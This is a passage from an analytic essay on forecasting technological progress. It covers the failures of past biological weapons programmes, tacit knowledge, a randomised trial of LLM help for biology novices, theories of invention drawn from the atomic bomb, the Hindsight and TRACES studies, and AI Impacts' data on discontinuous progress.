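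Lack of skill may not have been the only reason Aum's biological weapons failed. The leader, Shoko Asahara, gave important jobs to loyal followers, and a strict hierarchy made it hard for anyone to challenge a bad decision. A better-run group with the same training might have done more damage. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for many years, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one experienced scientist killed people with a biological weapon, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth.

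### The argument from tacit knowledge

The Soviet and Japanese cases are often cited as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. If a weapon depends on such skill, stealing or publishing the instructions helps less than one might expect.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic version of this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Staff of the American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that designers still relied on judgement built up over years, even though they had detailed computer models. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the early nuclear programmes and found that countries with access to earlier results often took about as long as the first one. They argued that if designers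 retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because a later generation would have to rediscover much of the skill.

The interviews seem to be stronger evidence than the comparison of countries. The Soviet Union, for example, spent much of its time finding uranium and building reactors, so its delay is weak evidence about its designers' skill. Designers do have a reason to emphasise how much depends on them, though this does not make them wrong.

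Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to biological weapons, where the materials are much less of an obstacle. She interviewed former weapons scientists and compared the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones such as Aum's. In her account, skill belongs to teams as much as to individuals, so it depends on stable staffing, good management and open communication, and all three are hard to maintain in a secret programme. This explains why the Soviet Union struggled despite having thousands of trained scientists. A weakness of the argument is that anyone can blame a failure on missing tacit knowledge afterwards. Predicting failures would require knowing beforehand which steps depend on it.

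Critics of the argument reply that the barrier is getting lower. Companies now make DNA to order and run experiments for clients, and machines do some work that used to require trained people. Large language models, AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, can also explain procedures and suggest what went wrong, which could help people acquire the skills they still need. But a novice would still have to know what to order and recognise when a result was wrong. Researchers can test whether AI provides enough help to overcome this.

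### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

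The participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete five tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. The tasks modelled the skills needed for a type of virus research that people could misuse. The researchers judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from. They had registered in advance that the main measure of success would be completing a core sequence of three tasks.

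Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to be statistically significant, and two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

The trial therefore cannot rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

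Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis, which is another reason to give it less weight than the main result.

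The trial offers mixed evidence on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn things from watching the work that they don't learn from text. People who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. However, 55 per cent of the group without language models completed that task, even though experts had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This counts against the tacit-knowledge argument and suggests that experts cannot reliably tell which steps depend on tacit knowledge.

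The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not measure whether novices could set up a project themselves. Two organisations funded the work, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

As of October 2026, the trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. Participants spent most of their time with systems released before July 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only in August. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

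### Where the difficulty lies

A country that wants an atomic bomb has to obtain separated uranium-235 or plutonium, and producing them took up most of the American bomb program's budget. Chemical and biological weapons have no comparable requirement. Many of their materials are cheap and have civilian uses, and the knowledge often comes from people working on dyes, pesticides or medicine. This makes early work hard for outsiders to spot. The nerve agent tabun, for example, was discovered in a pesticide laboratory in 1936, so watching weapons laboratories would not have revealed it.

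Factory production was still a serious obstacle to using chemical weapons on a military scale, as the French found with mustard gas and Aum with sarin. The claim that skill matters more than facilities fits biological weapons better. The Soviet Union had plenty of buildings and equipment, and its difficulties were mostly with expertise and organisation.

Skill of this kind does not fit neatly into Ord's distinction between insight and grind. People build it up steadily, as with grind, but extra funding cannot produce it quickly, and it can disappear when a team breaks up. Budgets and headcounts are therefore a poor guide to progress where skill is the main constraint. Anyone relying on them would have greatly overestimated the Soviet programme's success and had almost no warning of the gas attack at Ypres.

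## Who or what deserves the credit: individuals, the state of knowledge or large organisations?

The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons but developed few new ones, while Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction by himself in London. Historians, economists and sociologists have proposed four main accounts of where new technologies come from. These accounts differ on what would have happened if someone like Szilard had chosen another career, which matters for forecasting. If technologies depend on exceptional people, their dates are nearly unpredictable, but if they follow from what everyone in a field already knows, the dates should depend mostly on when the prerequisites are in place.

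### Four accounts of invention

The oldest account credits exceptional individuals. If it is right, removing one person could have delayed a technology by years, because nobody else was about to do the same thing.

The ripe-moment account credits the state of knowledge. It predicts multiple discovery, in which several people find the same idea independently at about the same time. In 1922 two American social scientists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that the supply of able people changes little between generations, so the timing of inventions must depend on the knowledge already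 available to inventors.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that many have a single author only because others stopped work when they saw the result in print. He still thought genius mattered, and concluded that a great scientist does alone what several lesser ones would otherwise have done between them. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently.

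The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher thought that explaining inventions by genius or by inevitability left out most of the work. In *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (first published in 1929), he described invention as a cumulative process in which somebody notices a problem, events bring together the materials for solving it, somebody has an insight, and a long period of revision makes the result usable. Nathan Rosenberg, another economic historian, emphasised the small improvements that follow a first version. The economist Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of older ones. On this account, a close look at any technology should reveal many contributions, most of them minor.

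In the fourth account, institutions choose the direction of progress. Its best-known statement about weapons is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance. MacKenzie argues that American missiles became steadily more accurate because particular laboratories and branches of the armed forces wanted accuracy and persuaded others to pay for it, not because this was the natural course of the technology, as many people came to believe. Airlines used similar guidance equipment, but once it was accurate enough for them, manufacturers competed on reliability and cost instead.

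| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional individuals | Removing one person shifts the date by years | Others reach the same idea within weeks |
| Ripe moment | Several people find an idea soon after its prerequisites exist | Long delays although every prerequisite exists |
| Accumulation | Many contributions, few of them decisive | One advance ends a long stalemate |
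| Institutions | Direction and pace follow what sponsors want | Progress without sponsors, or none despite them |

The hydrogen bomb fits poorly with the view that accumulated knowledge deserves the credit, because Teller and Ulam's idea ended nine years of failure. The intercontinental missile fits that view much better.

### How much a list of multiple discoveries can prove

Ogburn and Thomas's list leaves out ideas that only one person had, and it could not include ideas that were within reach but occurred to nobody. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price dealt with this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The chance that exactly *k* men grasp a given apple is approximately

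P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where λ is the average number of men per apple, in this case 1. About 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 15 will have four.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four, close to Price's numbers. Price's model gives the same total, although that must be a coincidence, because Merton and Barber were not sampling from a thousand ideas.

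If discovery works as Price's model describes, chance alone produces plenty of multiple discoveries, and no particular discovery is inevitable. Ideas with a single discoverer outnumber those with several, and more than a third of the ideas within reach go unfound. But the model leaves out Merton's point about publication. People stop looking for an idea once it is in print, so the counts understate how many people were on their way to finding it. The truth probably lies between Price's model and Merton's view that discoveries are nearly inevitable.

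### The chain reaction as a test

The chain reaction fits the ripe-moment account very well. According to Ord, only Szilard and, independently, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau (in 1934) thought of it in the six years before the news of fission came out in January 1939. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer then all thought of it within about a week. The rate of discovery had risen more than 400-fold, from one every three years to three in a week.

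Szilard began experiments to find a substance that could sustain a chain reaction, but he didn't know about fission, so he had little idea where to look. Once good physicists knew about fission, they could work out the rest in days.

We can estimate how much any single discoverer mattered from the expected wait for the next one. If discoverers turn up at random at a rate of *r* per week, that wait averages 1/*r* weeks, or a little over two days at three a week. Before 1939 the wait was much longer, but it hardly mattered because so little depended on the idea. Szilard gave his secret patent to the British Admiralty in 1936, and Ord finds that it played no part when Britain recognised the importance of atomic weapons three years later. Landau didn't publish either, although he mentioned the idea to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped start the British programme.

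All five were leading physicists, so their experience shows only that the idea was easy for people like them. Three of them were also reacting to the same news. That fits the view that the moment was ripe, but it makes their cases weak evidence of how ideas spread in general.

Fission itself fits less well, because physicists misread the evidence for four years. Still, others besides Hahn and Strassmann were close to discovering it. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić reported in 1938 that irradiated uranium yielded something resembling lanthanum, a far lighter element, but they did not conclude that the uranium nucleus had split. Without Hahn, somebody else would probably have recognised fission within a year or two, though this is a guess.

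Other ideas behind the bomb also had more than one source. Louis Turner, an American physicist, sent Szilard the theory of how to make plutonium for a bomb in May 1940, and the German programme understood plutonium's potential by July. The Germans did not get the idea from Turner, who had agreed to delay publication, but they may have been helped by Edwin McMillan's team at Berkeley, which had openly published its discovery of neptunium. However, Ord thinks that only the British and Soviet programmes definitely worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. Two of the five programmes is about what one would expect if several teams could have an idea but each might miss it.

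### People who may have moved the date

Ord nevertheless argues fairly strongly for the importance of individuals. He lists 16 people who had a large influence on the bomb's development or use, and writes that such people potentially changed the date of a working bomb "by up to a year or more". His claim is about the group, not each person on the list. The table sorts them by the kind of influence he describes, and Lawrence and Roosevelt appear in two rows.

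| Kind of influence | People on Ord's list |
|---|---|
| Discovery and design | Fermi, McMillan, Lawrence, Kistiakowsky |
| Winning or blocking support | Szilard, Briggs, Bush, Oliphant, Lawrence, Roosevelt |
| Running the project | Groves, Oppenheimer |
| Giving secrets to the Soviet Union | Cairncross, Fuchs |
| Diplomacy and the decision to use the bomb | Bohr, Roosevelt, Churchill, Truman |

Only four of the 16 people are listed for discovery or design. More are listed because they won support for the project or held it up, and these people were harder to bypass. Several physicists could have the same idea in the same week, but only Briggs chaired the American uranium committee. While he kept the British MAUD report to himself for five months, it made little difference how many other Americans would have understood it. Ord says that Bush also helped block faster progress, though Bush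 later helped bring in the Army. Looking only for heroes would miss how both men affected when the bomb was built.

Judging an official's influence means comparing him with whoever would otherwise have had the job. An average administrator would probably have moved faster than Briggs and more slowly than Groves. A more alert government might have saved about 14 months after the MAUD report, so Briggs and Bush together could plausibly have had an effect of about a year.

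It is less plausible that most of the scientists individually made much difference to the date. Without Kistiakowsky the plutonium bomb might have come much later, but the Americans would still have had the uranium bomb only three weeks after the first test. If Lawrence had never developed electromagnetic separation, the uranium bomb would have been set back, but the plutonium bomb would still have been ready in July. By paying for both kinds of bomb, the Americans made the date much less dependent on any one scientist. A bad committee chairman could still have delayed both, because they needed the same political support. The two bombs also shared some science and many staff, so losing Fermi, whose reactor work improved everyone's understanding of uranium, could have set back both.

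Szilard's effect is harder to judge. Ord credits him with the largest role in getting the US government involved, but the resulting committee spent little for three years, and it was a British report that changed minds in Washington. Szilard's letter to Roosevelt did lead to funding for some early experiments, and may have saved a few months.

Ord admits that his list is subjective. It probably favours people whose actions were easy to observe, and it is biased towards those who happened to have large effects. The second bias matters when estimating in advance how much influence a person will have. Many people lobbied officials during the war, and Oliphant is famous because his lobbying succeeded.

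Most science can survive the loss of one talented person because another can take over, but a country that drives out half a field loses the replacements too. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel prizes also emigrated shortly after Hitler came to power. Government policy drove these scientists out, so their loss supports the institutional account at least as much as the individual one.

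### Whose work the public could read about

The American government influenced which contributions to the atomic bomb the public could easily see. Most people first learned how the bomb was developed from the Smyth Report. Rebecca Press Schwartz (2008), in *The making of the history of the atomic bomb*, investigated why the report focused so heavily on physicists. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, quotes her two reasons: Smyth was a physicist with a physicist's sense of what was interesting, and officials thought that basic physics would reveal fewer critical secrets than chemistry or engineering.

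The security rules made this bias almost unavoidable. They allowed information that was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Smyth had meant to write a full account first and remove the secrets later, and his letters to Oppenheimer record the cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, says the censors removed the design work on the weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry but left the nuclear physics. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which took about a fifth of the project's money. For years afterwards Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists.

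Secrecy also put more individuals into the story. Groves and Conant asked Smyth to include more names. According to Wellerstein, Groves feared that scientists and contractors who received no public credit would seek it after the war and give away secrets in the process. Readers therefore learned more about the people and less about the work, which tends to make any technology look like the achievement of a few individuals.

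The staff at Los Alamos were more varied than the published account suggested. In August 1944 the divisions defined by their physics work had 20 per cent of the laboratory's staff, only slightly more than administration had.

Wellerstein thinks other readers of Schwartz have underestimated the first of her reasons, professional self-interest. Physicists championed the project and held many of its top positions, and another physicist edited Smyth's text. Wellerstein has some sympathy with the physicists' view. He notes that building a B-29 bomber also takes every kind of engineer, but there would be no aircraft without specialists in aerodynamics. Nuclear fission likewise distinguishes an atomic bomb from earlier weapons. This seems right, but a forecaster needs to ask both what made the bomb possible in principle and what took the most work.

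The historian Jimena Canales has suggested a third reason, that officials wanted to keep the public from associating the bomb with chemical weapons. Wellerstein rejects this because he has found no evidence for it in the archives, and because officials started worrying about comparisons with poison gas only after Hiroshima. Smyth's text was final by 31 July 1945, before the bombing.

Scholars still disagree about how misleading the Smyth Report was. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls the book an intelligence operation that made the bomb harder to copy. She adds that Princeton University Press sold out its first printing of 60,000 copies on the day of publication. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replies that the book was accurate and was meant to show the project's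 staff and journalists what they could discuss. He also points out that it included basic information about the big industrial plants. "Misinformation" does seem too strong, but an accurate book can still give readers the wrong idea of who did most of the work.

The bias may have lasted. Apart from Groves, Ord's list includes nobody whose main contribution was building the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which took most of the money. Perhaps those engineers were easier to replace than the physicists, but historians may also have had less reason to study them.

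### Two attempts to count contributions

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried a way of assigning credit that did not depend on fame. It asked teams of specialists to trace the origins of the new technology in 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. The *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how the teams looked for improvements over the equipment each system replaced, then followed each improvement back to a series of "events". An event was a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

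The teams found 710 events, all after 1945. They usually had about three months per system, and the project's director estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many events.

*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article by Sherwin and Isenson in *Science*, reported that better performance came largely from the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10 per cent of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system. This strongly supports the accumulation account, at least for weapons of a kind that already existed.

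Most controversially, Sherwin and Isenson credited 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two out of 700, to undirected science, meaning research that aims to expand knowledge without an assigned problem to solve. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events.

The results also support the institutional account. The Department of Defense had paid for about 85 per cent of the new knowledge directly, and about 95 per cent counting indirect support, such as defence contractors' own research. Based on total research spending, one would have expected other sponsors to supply about 40 per cent. The study found that universities, companies and military laboratories contributed roughly in proportion to their funding, with none clearly more productive than the others. However, military staff carried out the study and were tracing the sources of military equipment, so the large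 military share isn't very surprising.

Even this study found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from individuals who were not recognised experts at the time. In the cases the investigators looked into, the researcher had typically disagreed with colleagues about whether an approach was worth pursuing, moved elsewhere and found new funding.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned its own study. The Illinois Institute of Technology carried it out and published it in 1968 as TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*). It covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites for computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. Its histories went back as far as the 1850s, and it traced ferrites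 from crystal chemistry in 1895 through telecommunications and magnetic theory to computers in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events it identified were research done with no application in mind.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Subjects | 20 military systems | Five civilian innovations |
| How far back | 1945 | The 1850s |
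| Where the count ends | During the system's development | First introduction of the innovation |
| Share of undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

### How much the time window explains

The usual explanation for the gap is that Hindsight did not look back far enough, and its own results suggest this too. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem was used in a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that looks back less than 20 years will include most of the directed research and miss much of the undirected research. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this, and said their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

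The atomic bomb shows how much the starting date can affect who gets the credit. A count that began in September 1942, when the project got top priority, would consist almost entirely of work the Army paid for. A count from 1932 would also include James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron and Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission, neither of which was an attempt to build a weapon.

One can also use the TRACES figures to check how much of the gap the window accounts for. Of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were undirected research, 20 were research with a purpose and 10 were development. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the undirected events and 38 per cent of the purposeful ones had already happened. A 20-year window would therefore catch 21 undirected events and about 12 purposeful ones. Adding all 10 development events gives 43, of which undirected research makes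 up 49 per cent. With a 10-year window, its share is about 37 per cent.

So the window matters a great deal, but it can't explain the whole fall from 70 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study examined. Hindsight compared weapons with their predecessors, so it didn't count knowledge that both generations relied on. The basic theory of rockets, for example, would get no credit for an improved missile. TRACES picked things that were new in themselves and stopped counting when they first appeared, so it left out all the later engineering. Its teams also classified events separately and without detailed common rules, so they may have labelled some purposeful research as undirected.

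Defenders of Hindsight point out that its events became rarer towards the early end of the 20-year window, which would suggest that little remained to find before then. This defence is fairly weak, because undirected research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight's events could therefore have declined within the window even if there was another peak before it.

Both studies also gave every event equal weight. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, criticised Hindsight for this, because one of its few events from basic science was the creation of the transistor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded part of this point in its final report, saying that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. Counting events is therefore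 a poor way to find out which ones a technology needed.

Neither study included failures, so both have survivorship bias. The same is true of a follow-up by Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, which covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two infantry missiles.

The two results are compatible if undirected science matters most for the first version of a new kind of technology, and directed work for improving it. Forecasts of powerful AI then depend on whether it will be a new kind of technology or an improved version of today's systems. If it is an improved version, Hindsight is the better guide, although it does not imply that the remaining work will be predictable. Officials approved three of the systems it studied, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 aircraft, after being wrongly assured that all the necessary technology already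 existed. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the events came after development had begun. If powerful AI instead needs a new principle, TRACES suggests that much of the relevant research could already be decades old, without anyone knowing which parts will matter.

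## How often has a technology leapt far ahead of its past trend?

A technology can jump suddenly even after years of gradual work. The atomic bomb took six and a half years and many separate steps to develop, but in one test the strongest known explosive went from about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, to thousands of times its power. Extrapolating from past progress fails badly in such cases, so forecasters need to know how often these jumps happen.

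AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how AI might develop, spent several years collecting cases in which a technology jumped far ahead of its past trend. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years ahead of that trend the progress came.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. For each new record, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. For a straight line, the size of the jump in years is then:

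size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year, the last record was 600 units five years ago, and a new machine reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the new machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an example. The fastest steamships crossed at about 14 knots in 1858 and about 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 12 knots in 51 years, or 0.235 knots a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of 106 knots, 80 knots faster than the ships of 1909. Ships would have taken about 340 years to gain that much speed at the old rate. The flight came ten years after 1909, so it was about 330 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates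 351 years.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed curve. If ship speeds had been growing by a steady percentage, the same figures would imply growth of 1.2 per cent a year and a jump of only about 106 years. The choice of curve matters even more for the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if growth was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a faster-accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better.

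AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. The second test excludes many jumps in patchy records, where almost any new data point could look surprising.

### Ten events

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one of the trends studied. The number of trends is 37 in the introduction but 38 in the summary and on the project's main page.

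| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 |
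| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of these jumps. On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any given year. About 14 per cent of total progress came from these jumps.

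These rates are almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for abrupt progress. They collected around 90 suggestions, offered a bounty for more, and searched for images of abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore describes the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The data also contain errors. Grace would not be surprised if further checking changed one or two of the ten entries on the list, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

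Jumps were much more common in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. One reason may be that people can push a single feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice the rest. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and its owners never filled its holds.

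A technology's fame is also a poor guide to whether it leapt ahead of its past trend. Penicillin did not push American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases doctors used it for, far below their trend, because those deaths were already falling quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph did cause an enormous jump in how fast a short message could cross the Atlantic, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

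A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

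### The bomb's power and its price

The nuclear jump is the largest in the table. Between about 800 and the early 1940s, the best explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT per kilogram. That is two doublings, or about one every 570 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. That is another 11 doublings, which would have taken some 6,300 years at the old rate.

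AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend using more exact figures, and more than 3,000 years ahead on other reasonable readings of the trend. Fitting a straight line to the rounded figures would give over three million years. The exact number therefore means little, but no plausible curve through the earlier explosives comes close to the bomb.

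The price of an explosion changed much less. Just before take-off, an admiral reportedly asked the pilot of the Nagasaki bomber whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The table takes the cost of one more bomb from this anecdote and converts all prices to 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of the energy in one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
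| TNT, 1920 | about $10,400 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1940s | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

On these figures, the early bombs were a more expensive way to cause an explosion than TNT. The comparison is rough because the prices for conventional explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts calls its evidence on costs weak and concludes only that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper.

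Energy per dollar may still be the wrong measure for an air force. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a nuclear attack needs one plane, while a conventional attack of the same power needs many, and planes and crews cost far more than the explosives they carry. The cost of destroying a city could therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of the explosion did not.

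Grace suggests that costs should move more smoothly than performance because, if projects get a little cheaper every year, a project that is a great bargain this year would already have been worth doing last year. She admits that the bomb does not fit this well, since nobody had considered and rejected one before the discovery of fission. She also speculates that the bomb may have been a bargain at first, but that the United States paid for several methods at once to get it sooner, and could keep doing so until it was no better value than ordinary bombs. This matches Conant's reasons for pursuing every route in 1942.

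### How gradual work produces a leap

Steady progress can produce a sudden result if nothing works until every step is complete. If a project has ten equally hard steps and finishes one a year, it advances by 10 per cent of the total each year but produces nothing until the tenth. The Manhattan Project looked much like this from outside. By early July 1945 it had spent most of its money but had not yet caused a nuclear explosion.

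Physics made the bomb's leap much larger. According to *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), nuclear fuels store roughly 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. Grace also argues that a weak atomic bomb was hardly possible, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. However, later nuclear weapons had far smaller yields, so this minimum explains less than she suggests. The more important point is that a weak bomb probably would not have been any easier to build in 1945, with so little material available.

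She had made a better argument a month earlier, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear test. Even if bombs had grown smoothly more powerful over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The minimum amount of material a bomb needs can therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump.

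Concentrated spending made the atomic bomb arrive more suddenly. If the United States had spread the same work over 20 years, the first bomb would still have been far more powerful than TNT, but outsiders would have had longer to notice the effort. Wartime secrecy also made the bomb more of a surprise to the public than to the officials who had watched the factories go up. Sometimes spending produces a jump without any new science. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a celebrated engineer, wanted a gigantic ship and found people to pay for it.

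### Two jumps that trend-watchers could have foreseen

Some thresholds are visible in advance, such as the range of about 1,600 miles that an aircraft needed to cross the Atlantic non-stop. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly only hundreds of feet. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the same as that of the liner that held the Atlantic record in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aircraft could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships.

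Aircraft therefore got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they could fly far enough to cross nonstop, all that progress showed up in the record at once. A crossing a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's confirms that range was the threshold, because it took several flights and more than ten days, which was slower than a liner. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aircraft could have seen that the record was about to jump.

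The missile had an even firmer threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its journey, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest speed that will do is:

speed = √(gravity × range)

For 1,600 miles (about 2,570 kilometres), this comes to 5 kilometres per second. The missile climbs as well as moving forward, so its average speed over the ground is about 3.6 kilometres per second, or 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure. The airliner that made the previous jump in the record, in 1945, crossed at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could reach the other side would have been about 24 times as fast. The Soviet R-7 of 1957, the first intercontinental missile, flew at about 10,000 knots.

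Grace thinks someone who watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted this leap. That seems right about the size of the leap, though it is easier to say in hindsight. A forecaster would have had to follow rocket speeds, because rockets did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1957. There was no such trend to follow for the atomic bomb before December 1938, because nobody knew about fission.

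### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which had not been compiled to find jumps. He took 50 technologies from it, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the sample.

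This figure relies on Sempere's judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. There is some evidence that it did, at least by the stricter standard. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts also investigated, he had rated seven as plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found a jump in only three.

If three-sevenths of Sempere's 12 big cases would pass the stricter test, about five of the 50 technologies would qualify, or 10 per cent. Sempere guessed four. Eight cases are too few to establish the rate, and the two investigations counted different things, since a technology such as aviation contains many trends. Still, 10 per cent is probably a better starting point than 32 per cent for a technology that was not selected for looking abrupt.

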